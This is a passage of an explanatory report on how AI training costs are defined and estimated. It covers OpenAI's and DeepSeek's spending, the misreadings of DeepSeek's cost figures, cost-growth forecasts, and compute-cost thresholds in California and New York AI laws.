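Spending outside final runs has kept growing. Sevilla and colleagues estimated OpenAI's R&D in 2025 at about $15 billion:

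| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| R&D compute | $8.3 billion |
| Staff, including shares | $4.6 billion |
| Data | $1.0 billion |
| Other computing costs, such as networking | $0.6 billion |
| Offices and administration | $0.4 billion |

Staff account for 31% of the total, within the range that Cottier and colleagues found for earlier models. Spending on data has changed much more, and a cost estimate that leaves it out now misses a substantial expense. Known spending on data was negligible for GPT-4, but by 2025 OpenAI was paying $1 billion for human experts and for reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise.

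OpenAI's R&D spending in 2025 was even higher in the audited accounts, at $19.18 billion, according to Zitron, who says the *Financial Times* verified the documents. Microsoft received $10.59 billion of that, probably for computing, which is more than the $8.9 billion that Sevilla and colleagues estimated for all of OpenAI's R&D computing. With the audited total, 29% of the year's R&D is $5.6 billion, so the $5 billion charged to GPT-5 is about right, but only because two errors roughly cancel.

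The split of OpenAI's computing between research and users is less clear. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a roughly even split in 2025, after R&D took the larger share in 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Half of that is $8 billion, close to the estimate by Sevilla and colleagues. But in the accounts, R&D made up 62% of the $17.2 billion of expenses that OpenAI owed Microsoft. The rest probably includes Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, which isn't a computing cost, so R&D's true share of the computing may have been higher. OpenAI also rented from other suppliers, which may have handled more of the inference.

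None of these figures separates final runs from experiments. If final runs had stayed at 9.6% of R&D compute, OpenAI would have spent $0.8 billion to $1.0 billion on them in 2025. The estimate for GPT-5 is around $100 million, so the share may well have fallen, but that estimate could be several times too low if the model went through a long stretch of reinforcement learning.

Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its computing. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures for tracking AI development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that in one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6% of R&D compute and research carried out by AI systems used about 12%. Those categories don't show how much compute went to final training runs,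 and a single week could be misleading because a large run may start or stop at any time.

A more useful disclosure came in December 2026. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as writing that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and reports a clarification that this includes post-training. A reply points out that the claim covers only most of the year's Claude models, so the largest may have used more. At 34% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $165 million. Anthropic's accounts suggest that it spent between $2.4 billion and $5.4 billion on R&D compute in the first half of 2026. Four 10²⁶ FLOP models in those six months (an invented number) would have accounted for 12 to 28% of that spending, similar to the shares at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai.

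## Why was DeepSeek said to have spent both $6 million and over $1 billion?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts don't separate final training runs from the rest of their spending, whereas DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has published the cost of one final run and very little about anything else it spent. In December 2024 it put the cost of the final run for its V3 model at $5.576 million. A month later, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. The first figure is the rent on 2,048 chips for about two months, while the second is the purchase price of around 50,000 chips that DeepSeek shared with a hedge fund.

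### What the $5.576 million includes

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) uses the rental-price method. It gives the chip-hours for each stage and multiplies them by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The chips were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower networking, made for the Chinese market.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
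| Context extension (training on longer texts) | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The pre-training hours fit the other details DeepSeek gave. Each trillion tokens took 3.7 days on 2,048 chips, or about 180,000 chip-hours, and V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

Epoch AI found no evidence to support some people's suspicion that DeepSeek had understated its costs. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a sixth of GPT-4's total. Epoch AI calculated that DeepSeek's chips ran at about 23% of their peak speed with 8-bit numbers. Denain and Wu assumed a faster version of the H800, which would put utilisation at about 17%. Neither figure is suspiciously high, and Epoch AI thought the run was, if anything, surprisingly expensive.

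Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, accepted the $6 million figure but noted that outsiders can verify the model's size but not the number of tokens it was trained on. Even if DeepSeek had secretly used twice as many tokens, the cost would have risen by only about $5.3 million.

The $2 hourly price is also only an assumption, because DeepSeek didn't rent the servers, as DatacenterDynamics pointed out. The scaling formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predict about 2.5 million chip-hours for V3, close to the reported number, but a cost of only $2.9 million, mostly because the hourly price is lower, at about $1.16.

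The costs DeepSeek left out matter much more. Its report says the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a model to see how much that part matters.) DeepSeek didn't put a price on this work. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), the SemiAnalysis article behind the $1.6 billion estimate, says that one of V3's main innovations, a way of using less memory for long texts, took a team several months to develop. DeepSeek had already used it in V2, so only part of that cost would count toward V3.

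V3's post-training looks especially cheap at $10,000. DeepSeek took examples of reasoning from an existing model in its R1 series, and the table does not list the cost of training that model.

Computing for V3's whole development would have cost $7 million to $22 million if the multipliers of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues used applied to it. This is only a rough guide, because none of the projects behind those multipliers was DeepSeek's.

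### What the $1.6 billion includes

High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI for trading, bought 10,000 A100s in 2021 and spun off DeepSeek in May 2023. The two still shared chips and staff in January 2025. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million for operating the clusters. High-Flyer and DeepSeek used the chips for trading, inference, research and training, so even an accurate total would be a poor estimate of what any one model cost.

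Fifty thousand chips provide 438 million chip-hours in a year. V3's final run used 2.8 million, or 0.6% of that.

The number of chips is uncertain. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Most of the rest were presumably H20s, a much slower chip that Nvidia could still sell in China, and some of those may still have been on order. The H100s are the most disputed because US export rules banned their sale to China. In a June 2025 Reuters story carried by CTV News, US officials said that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s, while Nvidia said that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

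DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has since given a lower number, telling investors in May 2026 that the company had the equivalent of 20,000 "H" chips, presumably H100s. The figure comes from a Chinese news site's summary of a leaked transcript, 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, report that an institution that invested in DeepSeek confirmed that the transcript is genuine.

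The two counts are closer than they look, because an H20 has about 15% of an H100's peak speed. By that measure, 20,000 H800s and H100s plus 30,000 H20s would equal about 24,500 H100s. But DeepSeek had 16 more months to buy chips before Liang gave his count, so SemiAnalysis's count may have been too high. Liang may also have left out chips that belong to High-Flyer.

The cost is uncertain too. The $1.6 billion works out at $32,000 per chip for 50,000 chips. Amodei put the same number of chips at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each, probably excluding servers. At $32,000 each, 20,000 chips would cost $640 million. Patel and colleagues were most confident in a figure not far below that, more than $500 million invested in GPUs by DeepSeek.

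### The $294,000 for R1

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on January 20, 2025. It didn't disclose the training cost until September, when Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published a peer-reviewed account in *Nature*. The breakdown also appears in the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own paper, again at $2 per H800-hour:

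| Step | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a first reasoning model | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

All these steps started from V3's existing base model. R1's final training run, as defined here, includes the pre-training of that base model, so it cost about $5.9 million. The $294,000 covers 5% of that and also leaves out earlier experiments on A100s with a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek mentioned but didn't give a cost for.

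In January, Patel and colleagues suggested that DeepSeek hadn't said how much computing R1 used because disclosing it would reveal how many GPUs the company had. The later disclosure gives little support to that theory, because the main steps used only 512 chips, a quarter of V3's cluster, though the experiments could have used many more.

Epoch AI had estimated that the step from V3 to R1 cost about $1 million. This was a good guess given how little DeepSeek had published, but it may have been close partly by luck. Epoch AI assumed 65,536 attempts at problems in each training step, while DeepSeek used only 512 when it trained a smaller version of R1-Zero. If the full-sized R1-Zero also used 512, Epoch AI's estimate of the FLOP used to train it was more than a hundred times too high. Spreading so few FLOP over 101,000 chip-hours would mean utilisation of only about 1%, the bottom of one of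 Denain and Wu's ranges for reinforcement learning.

### How the figures were misread

The $6 million figure was sound as the cost of a final training run. The first mistake was to treat it as everything DeepSeek had spent to create its models. Gavin Baker, an investor quoted by Fortune (2025), called it wildly misleading to give R1's cost as $6 million, and pointed to the research that DeepSeek had said it excluded.

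Critics then made the opposite mistake. TweakTown's *DeepSeek misled the AI market, training costs range in the billions* presented SemiAnalysis's estimate of the cost of all the hardware as the cost of training. The article accused DeepSeek of hiding a cost it had never claimed to report, and attributed to its models the cost of chips that a hedge fund also used for trading.

The $294,000 figure caused more confusion in September. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China’s Astonishing DeepSeek* gave it as the cost of the model. The Reuters story didn't mention V3 and reported the figure alongside Sam Altman's statement that "foundational model training" had cost OpenAI much more than $100 million. Dividing $100 million by $294,000 makes DeepSeek look 340 times cheaper, but the ratio is about 17 when V3's cost is included. Reuters also wrote that R1 trained for 80 hours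 in total, but that covers only the $82,000 step, and R1-Zero took another 198 hours.

ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared the $294,000 figure for training R1 with Amodei's projection that a future model could cost $100 billion.

Other outlets were at least partly right. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* has $300,000 in its subheading, but the article explains that this came on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* also states that the figure excludes V3. The $6 million figure was still disputed in November 2026, when *Deepseek，慌啥子嘛*, an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, described podcasts that called it a misreading and put the real cost at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars.

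### Why Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the fairer comparison

In January 2025, Amodei rejected the claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost US companies billions. He cited Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he said cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He also denied rumours that the model's training had involved a larger or more expensive one, which would have added a hidden cost.

This was a much better comparison because both figures are for training one model rather than running a company. The models were also roughly similar in ability, although Amodei considered Sonnet clearly better at some tasks, such as real-world programming. If "a few" means two to five, Sonnet cost $20 million to $50 million, or about 4 to 9 times as much as V3. The saving is real, but the ratio is far below the several hundred that comes from dividing billions by $6 million.

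Amodei argued that even this saving was no surprise. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. He described V3 as close to US models that were 7 to 10 months older, but judged it enough worse than them that matching it would take about half the training cost. He counted a full year of falling costs and concluded that a model like V3 could be about eight times cheaper than the older US models without any unusual breakthrough. With a gap of 7 to 10 months, the same reasoning gives about 4.5 to 6.3 times.

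Both the fourfold decline and the twofold gap are Amodei's judgements. He runs a competitor and was arguing for stricter export controls, so the eightfold figure deserves some caution. He also didn't explain how Anthropic had priced its chips. But the basic comparison doesn't depend on his estimate of the trend, and moderate differences in chip prices wouldn't raise a cost from tens of millions of dollars to billions.

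### The market reaction

V3's cost had been public for about a month when R1 came out and investors began selling technology shares. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. Investors feared that if developers could train strong models so cheaply, they would need far fewer chips.

The $6 million figure was weak evidence for that because it left out research, which takes up most of a frontier developer's computing. Amodei called the fall "baffling" and expected companies to spend any savings on training better models. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek's models were already increasing demand for GPUs and pushing up H100 prices. The GPU shortage of 2026 suggests they were right about the direction of demand.

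### From $294,000 to $2.5 billion

The table below changes one part of the definition at a time. For the third row, 2,048 chips at SemiAnalysis's average price of $32,000 each would cost about $66 million. That average mixes different kinds of chips, so V3's cluster could have cost much more or less.

The two steps after that are missing because nobody outside DeepSeek knows how it divided its chips between particular models, other research, inference and High-Flyer's trading. Funding data can't fill this gap, because High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's early work. *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026) dates the first outside investment to June 2026, long after R1. According to media reports cited by 虎嗅网, DeepSeek has hired a bank to prepare for a share listing in Shanghai, and the accounts in a prospectus might show what it spent on research.

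The table also omits staff costs. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's workforce at about 150 people. Cottier and colleagues assumed a median of $330,000 a year for US developers. At that rate, DeepSeek's staff would cost about $50 million a year, or nine times V3's computing bill. DeepSeek may have paid less on average, but staff were probably still a large expense compared with the final run.

| What the figure includes | Change from the row above | Cost |
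|---|---|---|
| Turning V3's base model into R1 | Starting point | $0.3 million |
| R1's full final training run | Add the training of V3 | $5.9 million |
| The 2,048-chip cluster | Buy the chips instead of renting them | about $66 million |
| Hardware for developing V3 and R1 | Add chips for their experiments and failed runs | Unknown |
| Hardware for all of DeepSeek's R&D | Add chips for other models and general research | Unknown |
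| All hardware shared with High-Flyer | Add chips for inference and trading | about $1.6 billion, possibly much less |
| All hardware and its operation | Add $944 million in operating costs | about $2.5 billion |

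## How does the choice of method change forecasts?

A forecast of training costs needs a starting level and a growth rate. The definition of cost can change the starting level twentyfold, as it does for GPT-4, but it has much less effect on the growth rate. For example, if renting always costs twice as much as the amortised hardware, both costs rise at the same rate.

### How fast do training costs grow?

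Cottier and colleagues estimated growth rates by fitting a trend to the costs of models that were among the ten most compute-intensive at release:

| Measure of cost | Growth per year | 90% interval | Estimates used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and energy | 2.4 times | 2.0 to 2.9 | 41 |
| The same, without models trained on TPUs | 3.0 times | 2.4 to 3.7 | 22 |
| Cloud rental | 2.5 times | 2.1 to 3.1 | 36 |
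| Hardware acquisition | 2.5 times | 2.1 to 3.0 | 40 |

The three main growth rates are almost the same. Leaving out Google's TPUs, whose costs are partly guesswork, changes the growth rate more than switching accounting methods does.

Amortised costs and purchase prices don't have to grow at the same rate, however. Training runs were getting about 1.2 times longer each year, and a longer run uses up more of the hardware's life. Amortised costs should therefore have grown faster, with purchase prices only about doubling each year. Cottier and colleagues found that purchase prices grew by a factor of 2.5 a year instead, and attributed the discrepancy to the different models in each sample.

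Growth calculated from two models can also differ from growth across the whole sample. Amortised cost rose from $40 million for GPT-4 to $490 million for Grok 4, or 2.9 times a year. At rental prices, it rose from Stanford HAI's $79 million for GPT-4 to the same $490 million, or 2.2 times a year. The rental figure grew more slowly because the gap between the costs of renting and owning had closed by 2025.

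An earlier Epoch AI study, from January 2023, found that costs grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year (90% interval 0.37 to 0.56), or about 3.1 times, across 124 systems of all sizes released between 2009 and 2022. For the 25 largest systems since late 2015, growth was only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or 1.6 times. The 2024 rate of 2.4 times a year equals 0.38 orders of magnitude.

Most of the change probably comes from which models each study included. The 2023 study defined "large-scale" systems as those far above the general trend in computation. That definition included some extremely large early systems, such as the Go-playing AlphaGo Zero, which made later growth look slow. The 2024 study compared each model with others available at the time, and its data ran to the end of 2023, so it included GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. It also used prices for specific chips where possible, whereas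 the main 2023 estimate used a general trend in GPU performance per dollar. The 2023 study assumed 35% utilisation and a two-year hardware life for every system, so these assumptions affected its cost levels but not its growth rates.

In the latest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated in November 2026), training costs grow faster still, at 3.5-fold a year. This roughly fits its other figures, since costs should grow about 3.4-fold if training computation grows fivefold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. The computation trend covers only language models since 2020, which may explain much of the difference from the 2.4-fold rate.

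### How many years is a tenfold gap worth?

If two definitions give different costs but the same growth rate, one cost reaches any given amount a fixed time before the other:

years = log(ratio of the two costs) ÷ log(growth per year)

| Ratio | Example | At 2.4 times a year | At 3.5 times a year | At 4 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Renting compared with amortising | 0.8 years | 0.6 years | 0.5 years |
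| 10 | OpenAI's R&D compute compared with its final runs | 2.6 years | 1.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 20 | Buying GPT-4's cluster compared with amortising it | 3.4 years | 2.4 years | 2.2 years |

The faster costs grow, the less the definition of cost affects when they are forecast to reach a given level. Over a long enough forecast, uncertainty about the growth rate matters more than the definition. After about eight years, costs growing at 2.9 times a year, the top of the interval for amortised costs, would be 20 times as high as costs that started at the same level and grew at 2.0 times a year.

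The 2023 study shows how much the growth rate can matter when forecasting the year one training run would cost $233 billion, about 1% of US GDP in 2021. The study got 2032 by extending the growth trend for all systems from the most expensive run in its data, which cost $3.27 million. The author's best guess was 2040, based on a cost of $380 million in 2025 and growth of only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. The $380 million was a good guess, given Grok 4's $490 million, although its 90% range was wide, from $55 million to $1.5 billion.

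### Has anyone trained a billion-dollar model?

Cottier and colleagues forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They started from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 and applied growth of 2.4 times a year. The same calculation with other definitions gives very different dates:

| Definition | GPT-4's cost | Growth per year | Reaches $1 billion |
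|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and energy | $40 million | 2.4 times | November 2026 |
| Cloud rental | $79 million | 2.5 times | December 2025 |
| Hardware acquisition | $800 million | 2.5 times | June 2023 |

The date of the first billion-dollar model therefore varies by nearly three and a half years, depending on how cost is defined. Even for amortised cost alone, the 90% interval for growth gives dates from March 2026 to November 2027.

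With less than a month to go, the forecast looks likely to be too high by a factor of about 2 to 2.6, based on published estimates. The most expensive known run is still Grok 4, at $490 million in Epoch AI's separate analysis or probably $388 million in its main database. Poleg's chart of the database, which runs to July 2026, also shows the record in the hundreds of millions.

When Grok 4 came out in mid-2025, the forecast trend implied a record training cost of about $305 million. Grok 4 cost more than that, which put it roughly half a year ahead of the trend. If costs had kept growing at 2.4 times a year from there, the record would have passed $1 billion around May 2026, but no run more expensive than Grok 4 has appeared in the public data.

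A developer may still have spent $1 billion training a model without outsiders knowing. Epoch AI says it has limited data on closed models after early 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. If half of that went to R&D, as in 2025, a $1 billion run would take only 4% of the R&D budget. GPT-4.5 took about 8% in 2024.

The hardware for a $1 billion training run also exists. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At $2 per H100-hour, using all of it for about two weeks would cost $1 billion. Anthropic rents part of that capacity, but a developer with a fifth of it could finish such a run in ten weeks.

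However, at $2 an hour for an H100 running in 16-bit at 34% utilisation, $1 billion buys about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and most of Anthropic's frontier models reportedly used no more than 10²⁶. Grok 4 would have cost close to $1 billion on these assumptions, so the result also depends on how efficiently xAI used its chips. The forecast may turn out to be nearly right, but there is no good public evidence yet that it has come true.

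### Was Amodei right about 2024?

In April 2024, Dario Amodei predicted that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year, and up to $10 billion on one within the next two years. Cottier and colleagues interpret the first figure as an amortised cost. Their reading is plausible because GPT-4's hardware had already cost nearly $1 billion to buy, so the prediction would have implied almost no growth if it referred to acquisition cost.

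The best-documented large training run of 2024 is GPT-4.5's, which cost about $390 million at the midpoint of Epoch AI's inputs. If those inputs vary independently, the chance that the run cost $900 million or more is about 5%.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) is less consistent about the cost. Its main example uses about $200 million for GPT-4.5's pre-training, while a footnote puts the expected cost of the whole run slightly below Grok 4's roughly $500 million. Neither figure is close to $1 billion. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, doesn't support the prediction either, since its FLOP would cost about $520 million under the H100 assumptions above.

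Development cost comes much closer to $1 billion: Cottier and colleagues' median multiplier of 2.2 puts it at about $860 million before staff pay. A year's rent for the whole cluster would also have been close, at $1.2 billion for 63,000 H100s at $2.12 an hour each.

Amodei's figure was too low for the cost of buying the hardware. Even 40,000 chips would have cost $1.3 billion at $32,000 each, SemiAnalysis's average for DeepSeek's servers. His prediction was therefore about right for the cost of developing GPT-4.5, but too high for its final training run and too low for its hardware.

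The $10 billion prediction has been less accurate, as the largest known final run since then cost about a twentieth of that. Hardware spending did reach the predicted scale. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion, although this doesn't mean that Anthropic trained any one model on the whole site.

### When company spending is a poor guide

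A top-down forecast might assume that training runs grow as fast as a company's computing bill. For the cost of the largest run, this leaves out three shares that can all change:

largest run = company's computing × R&D share × final runs' share of R&D × largest run's share of final runs

OpenAI's figures for 2024 and 2025 show how badly the shortcut can fail. The 2024 total comes from Epoch AI's analysis of that year, and the 2025 total is the reported $16 billion. The R&D figures are the ones Epoch AI used to compare the two years.

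| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computing | $6.8 billion | $16 billion | 2.4 times |
| R&D compute | $5 billion | about $9 billion | 1.8 times |
| Final run | GPT-4.5: about $390 million | GPT-5: about $100 million | 0.3 times |

Scaling GPT-4.5's cost by the growth in OpenAI's computing bill would have predicted a cost of about $920 million for GPT-5, roughly nine times the estimate based on its FLOP. The FLOP-based estimate may be too low, but Epoch AI thinks it very likely that GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5.

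The reason is that developers changed how they improve models. Until about September 2024, developers of most language models used around 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made extra post-training far more useful. Epoch AI estimates, from limited data, that these methods could match a model's earlier performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a developer cuts pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million and still spends $2 million on post-training, so the final run costs $22 million instead of $202 million.

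The total cost of development does not necessarily fall. Finding reinforcement learning methods that work takes a lot of experiments, which are slower and more expensive on larger models. Developers also need good tasks for the model to practise on. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model than GPT-4.5 because it was under too much competitive pressure to wait until it had worked out how to do so on one that large.

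Such savings may not last. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training computation tenfold every four months. In the example above, eight months at that pace would raise the cost of post-training from $2 million to $200 million, and the total to $220 million, more than the original run cost. This is partly why Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more computation than GPT-4.5. A shortage of training tasks could slow that growth, and the available data don't yet show whether the prediction about GPT-6 was right.

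Forecasts also depend on whether "frontier" means the largest models or the best ones. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times as much computation as GPT-4. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training run would have grown 56-fold in that time. A trend fitted to the largest models can therefore greatly overestimate what the best models cost to train.

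Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts recent growth in spending on computing at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. If the cost of the largest training run had grown fourfold a year from GPT-4's $40 million, it would now be about $7 billion, some 14 times the cost of Grok 4. Much of the companies' extra spending has instead gone to inference and experiments.

### How large a run can a budget pay for?

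A budget can still set a ceiling on training runs. A developer with $50 billion for R&D compute in one year can spend $5 billion on final runs if they take 10% of the budget, roughly their share at OpenAI in 2024. If they take 30%, the ceiling is $15 billion. The table also includes 1%, about GPT-5's share of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025, and converts each amount using the same H100 assumptions as before.

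| Share for final runs | Cost of final runs | FLOP | H100s needed for 95 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.5 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ | 110,000 |
| 10% | $5 billion | 3 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 million |
| 30% | $15 billion | 9 × 10²⁷ | 3.3 million |

These totals cover all the developer's final runs, so they equal the cost of a single model only if the cost of the other runs is negligible. A single $15 billion run would take about seven months on all of Colossus 2, so the available hardware may limit the largest run before money does, although several data centres could share the work.

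No company has shown that it spends 30% of its R&D compute on final runs. Denain and Wu's highest estimate was 22.6%, for MiniMax, and depended heavily on one uncertain model. They suggest that companies behind the frontier might be able to spend a larger share on final runs because they can copy ideas that others have tested. The evidence for this pattern is weak, since Z.ai's 12.3% doesn't fit it.

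The ceilings also depend on what the budget covers. OpenAI's $50 billion for 2026 includes inference as well as R&D. If R&D takes half, the 10% and 30% ceilings fall to $2.5 billion and $7.5 billion.

Cash and current revenue are poor guides to the most a developer can spend on computing, because it can also borrow or lease. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing the chips and data centres that Anthropic is leasing, and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth at the leading developers.

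### Forecasting training computation

A forecast of computation can start from the price of a cluster:

FLOP = purchase price × peak FLOP per second per dollar × utilisation × length of the run in seconds

This formula needs the acquisition cost. An amortised cost already reflects the length of the run, so using it here would count the length twice. For GPT-4, that mistake would make the estimate of computation about 20 times too low, equivalent to about two years of growth if computation grows 4.6-fold a year.

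Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses acquisition cost in this way. In its median forecast, spending on the largest cluster grows about threefold a year and reaches $200 billion by 2030, while training computation grows 4.6-fold a year. The two rates are compatible if, each year, chips become about 30% more cost-effective and runs become 20% longer, since 3 × 1.3 × 1.2 is about 4.7.

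The $200 billion is the cost of buying the hardware, not of a training run. Buying hardware usually costs 10 to 100 times as much as the amortised charge for one run, so the equivalent amortised cost is roughly $2 billion to $20 billion. Epoch AI's conservative and aggressive forecasts for the cluster, $30 billion and $1 trillion, differ by a similar factor.

A forecast that starts from R&D spending needs an explicit assumption about the share of that spending that goes to final training runs. Raising the share from 10% to 30% would triple the largest run if everything else stayed the same, but a developer can't keep tripling it. If OpenAI's largest run now takes only about 1% of R&D compute, it could grow much faster than the company's budget for a year or two. After that, it could grow only about as fast as R&D compute.

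Growth in R&D compute is also limited. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their capacity every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the world's supply. For them to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

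## Which cost figure answers which practical question?

A hypothetical developer spends $600 million on R&D compute in a year, including $60 million (at rental prices) on the final training run of its only released model. That share, a tenth, is close to OpenAI's in 2024. Lawmakers deciding whether to regulate this company, rivals hoping to match it and investors asking whether its model makes money need different cost figures.

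### Which developers does a law cover?

SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions. Its text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covers a model if training used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and the computing cost more than $100 million at "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training".

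New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, combined the same two thresholds. Its definition of compute cost, given in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), counts only "compute used in the final training run" and prices it at average published US cloud rates when training starts.

Both definitions use the rental-price method, even for developers that own their chips. This is sensible for a law because two companies that train identical models get the same cost. If the law used acquisition cost, the imaginary developer would exceed the limit only if it had bought its cluster rather than rented it. For GPT-4, the purchase price was about 13 times the rental estimate, a ratio that would turn $60 million into roughly $760 million. Amortised cost would create a loophole for developers that own their chips, since a run worth $150 million at cloud prices might cost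 its owner only $75 million.

The word "final" also matters. An earlier draft of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, referred only to "compute used in training a model", which a court might have read as including experiments. Counting them with the median multiplier of 2.2 that Cottier and colleagues used would raise the imaginary developer's $60 million to $132 million.

The $100 million threshold was a late addition to SB 1047. According to *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the amendment that added it also removed an alternative capability test, which covered models expected to be as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. The dollar condition alone would have excluded few models at first. At $2 per H100-hour and 34% utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $165 million in 16-bit, so only a developer that trained in 8-bit, at about $83 million, would have fallen below the threshold.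 The article calls the amendment a severe weakening, but losing the capability test probably mattered more than adding the dollar condition.

Over time, the dollar condition would have excluded more models. If chip rental prices fell as fast as chip performance per dollar improves, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost less than $100 million after about 15 months, even at 16-bit precision. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the FLOP threshold from 2027, but the $100 million threshold could only have risen with inflation.

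### Why did legislators switch to FLOP and revenue?

SB 53, the California law that followed the veto, also began with a dollar threshold. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes a March 2025 version that applied to anyone who had trained a model using at least $100 million of computing. By July the bill used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP instead.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis from that month, quotes the expert group that Newsom set up after the veto. The group thought training computation might still be the best measure of scale, because dataset size and monetary cost are "difficult to calibrate across different developers". It recommended using computation only as an easy first filter. The July bill also directed the state's attorney general to prefer definitions that a developer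 can apply before training and that outsiders can verify.

The committee added the revenue threshold for a different reason, to avoid burdening startups. It set the minimum at $100 million a year and cited a figure from Anthropic. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* had suggested possible cut-offs of about $100 million in revenue, or about $1 billion in R&D or capital spending. By September the threshold had risen to $500 million, one of several changes that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed to opposition to the bill. A developer that passes the FLOP test but earns less than $500 million still has to report serious incidents and publish basic information about its models. Only larger developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

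New York then replaced its compute-based definition of a large developer with California's $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Governor Kathy Hochul had negotiated the change to give the two states a common benchmark, the National Law Review reports. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) finds the two laws' scopes almost identical. Both add the computation used for later fine-tuning to that of the original run, the chart notes, but neither counts a developer's other research.

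Under the same H100 assumptions, the imaginary developer's $60 million buys about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 16-bit precision. The table shows how each rule applies to this example.

| Rule | Main test | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million | No |
| SB 53, March 2025 version | At least $100 million of computing for one model | No |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million for the final run | No |
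| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million of revenue | No, whatever its revenue |
| An invented rule based on R&D compute | Over $100 million a year | Yes |

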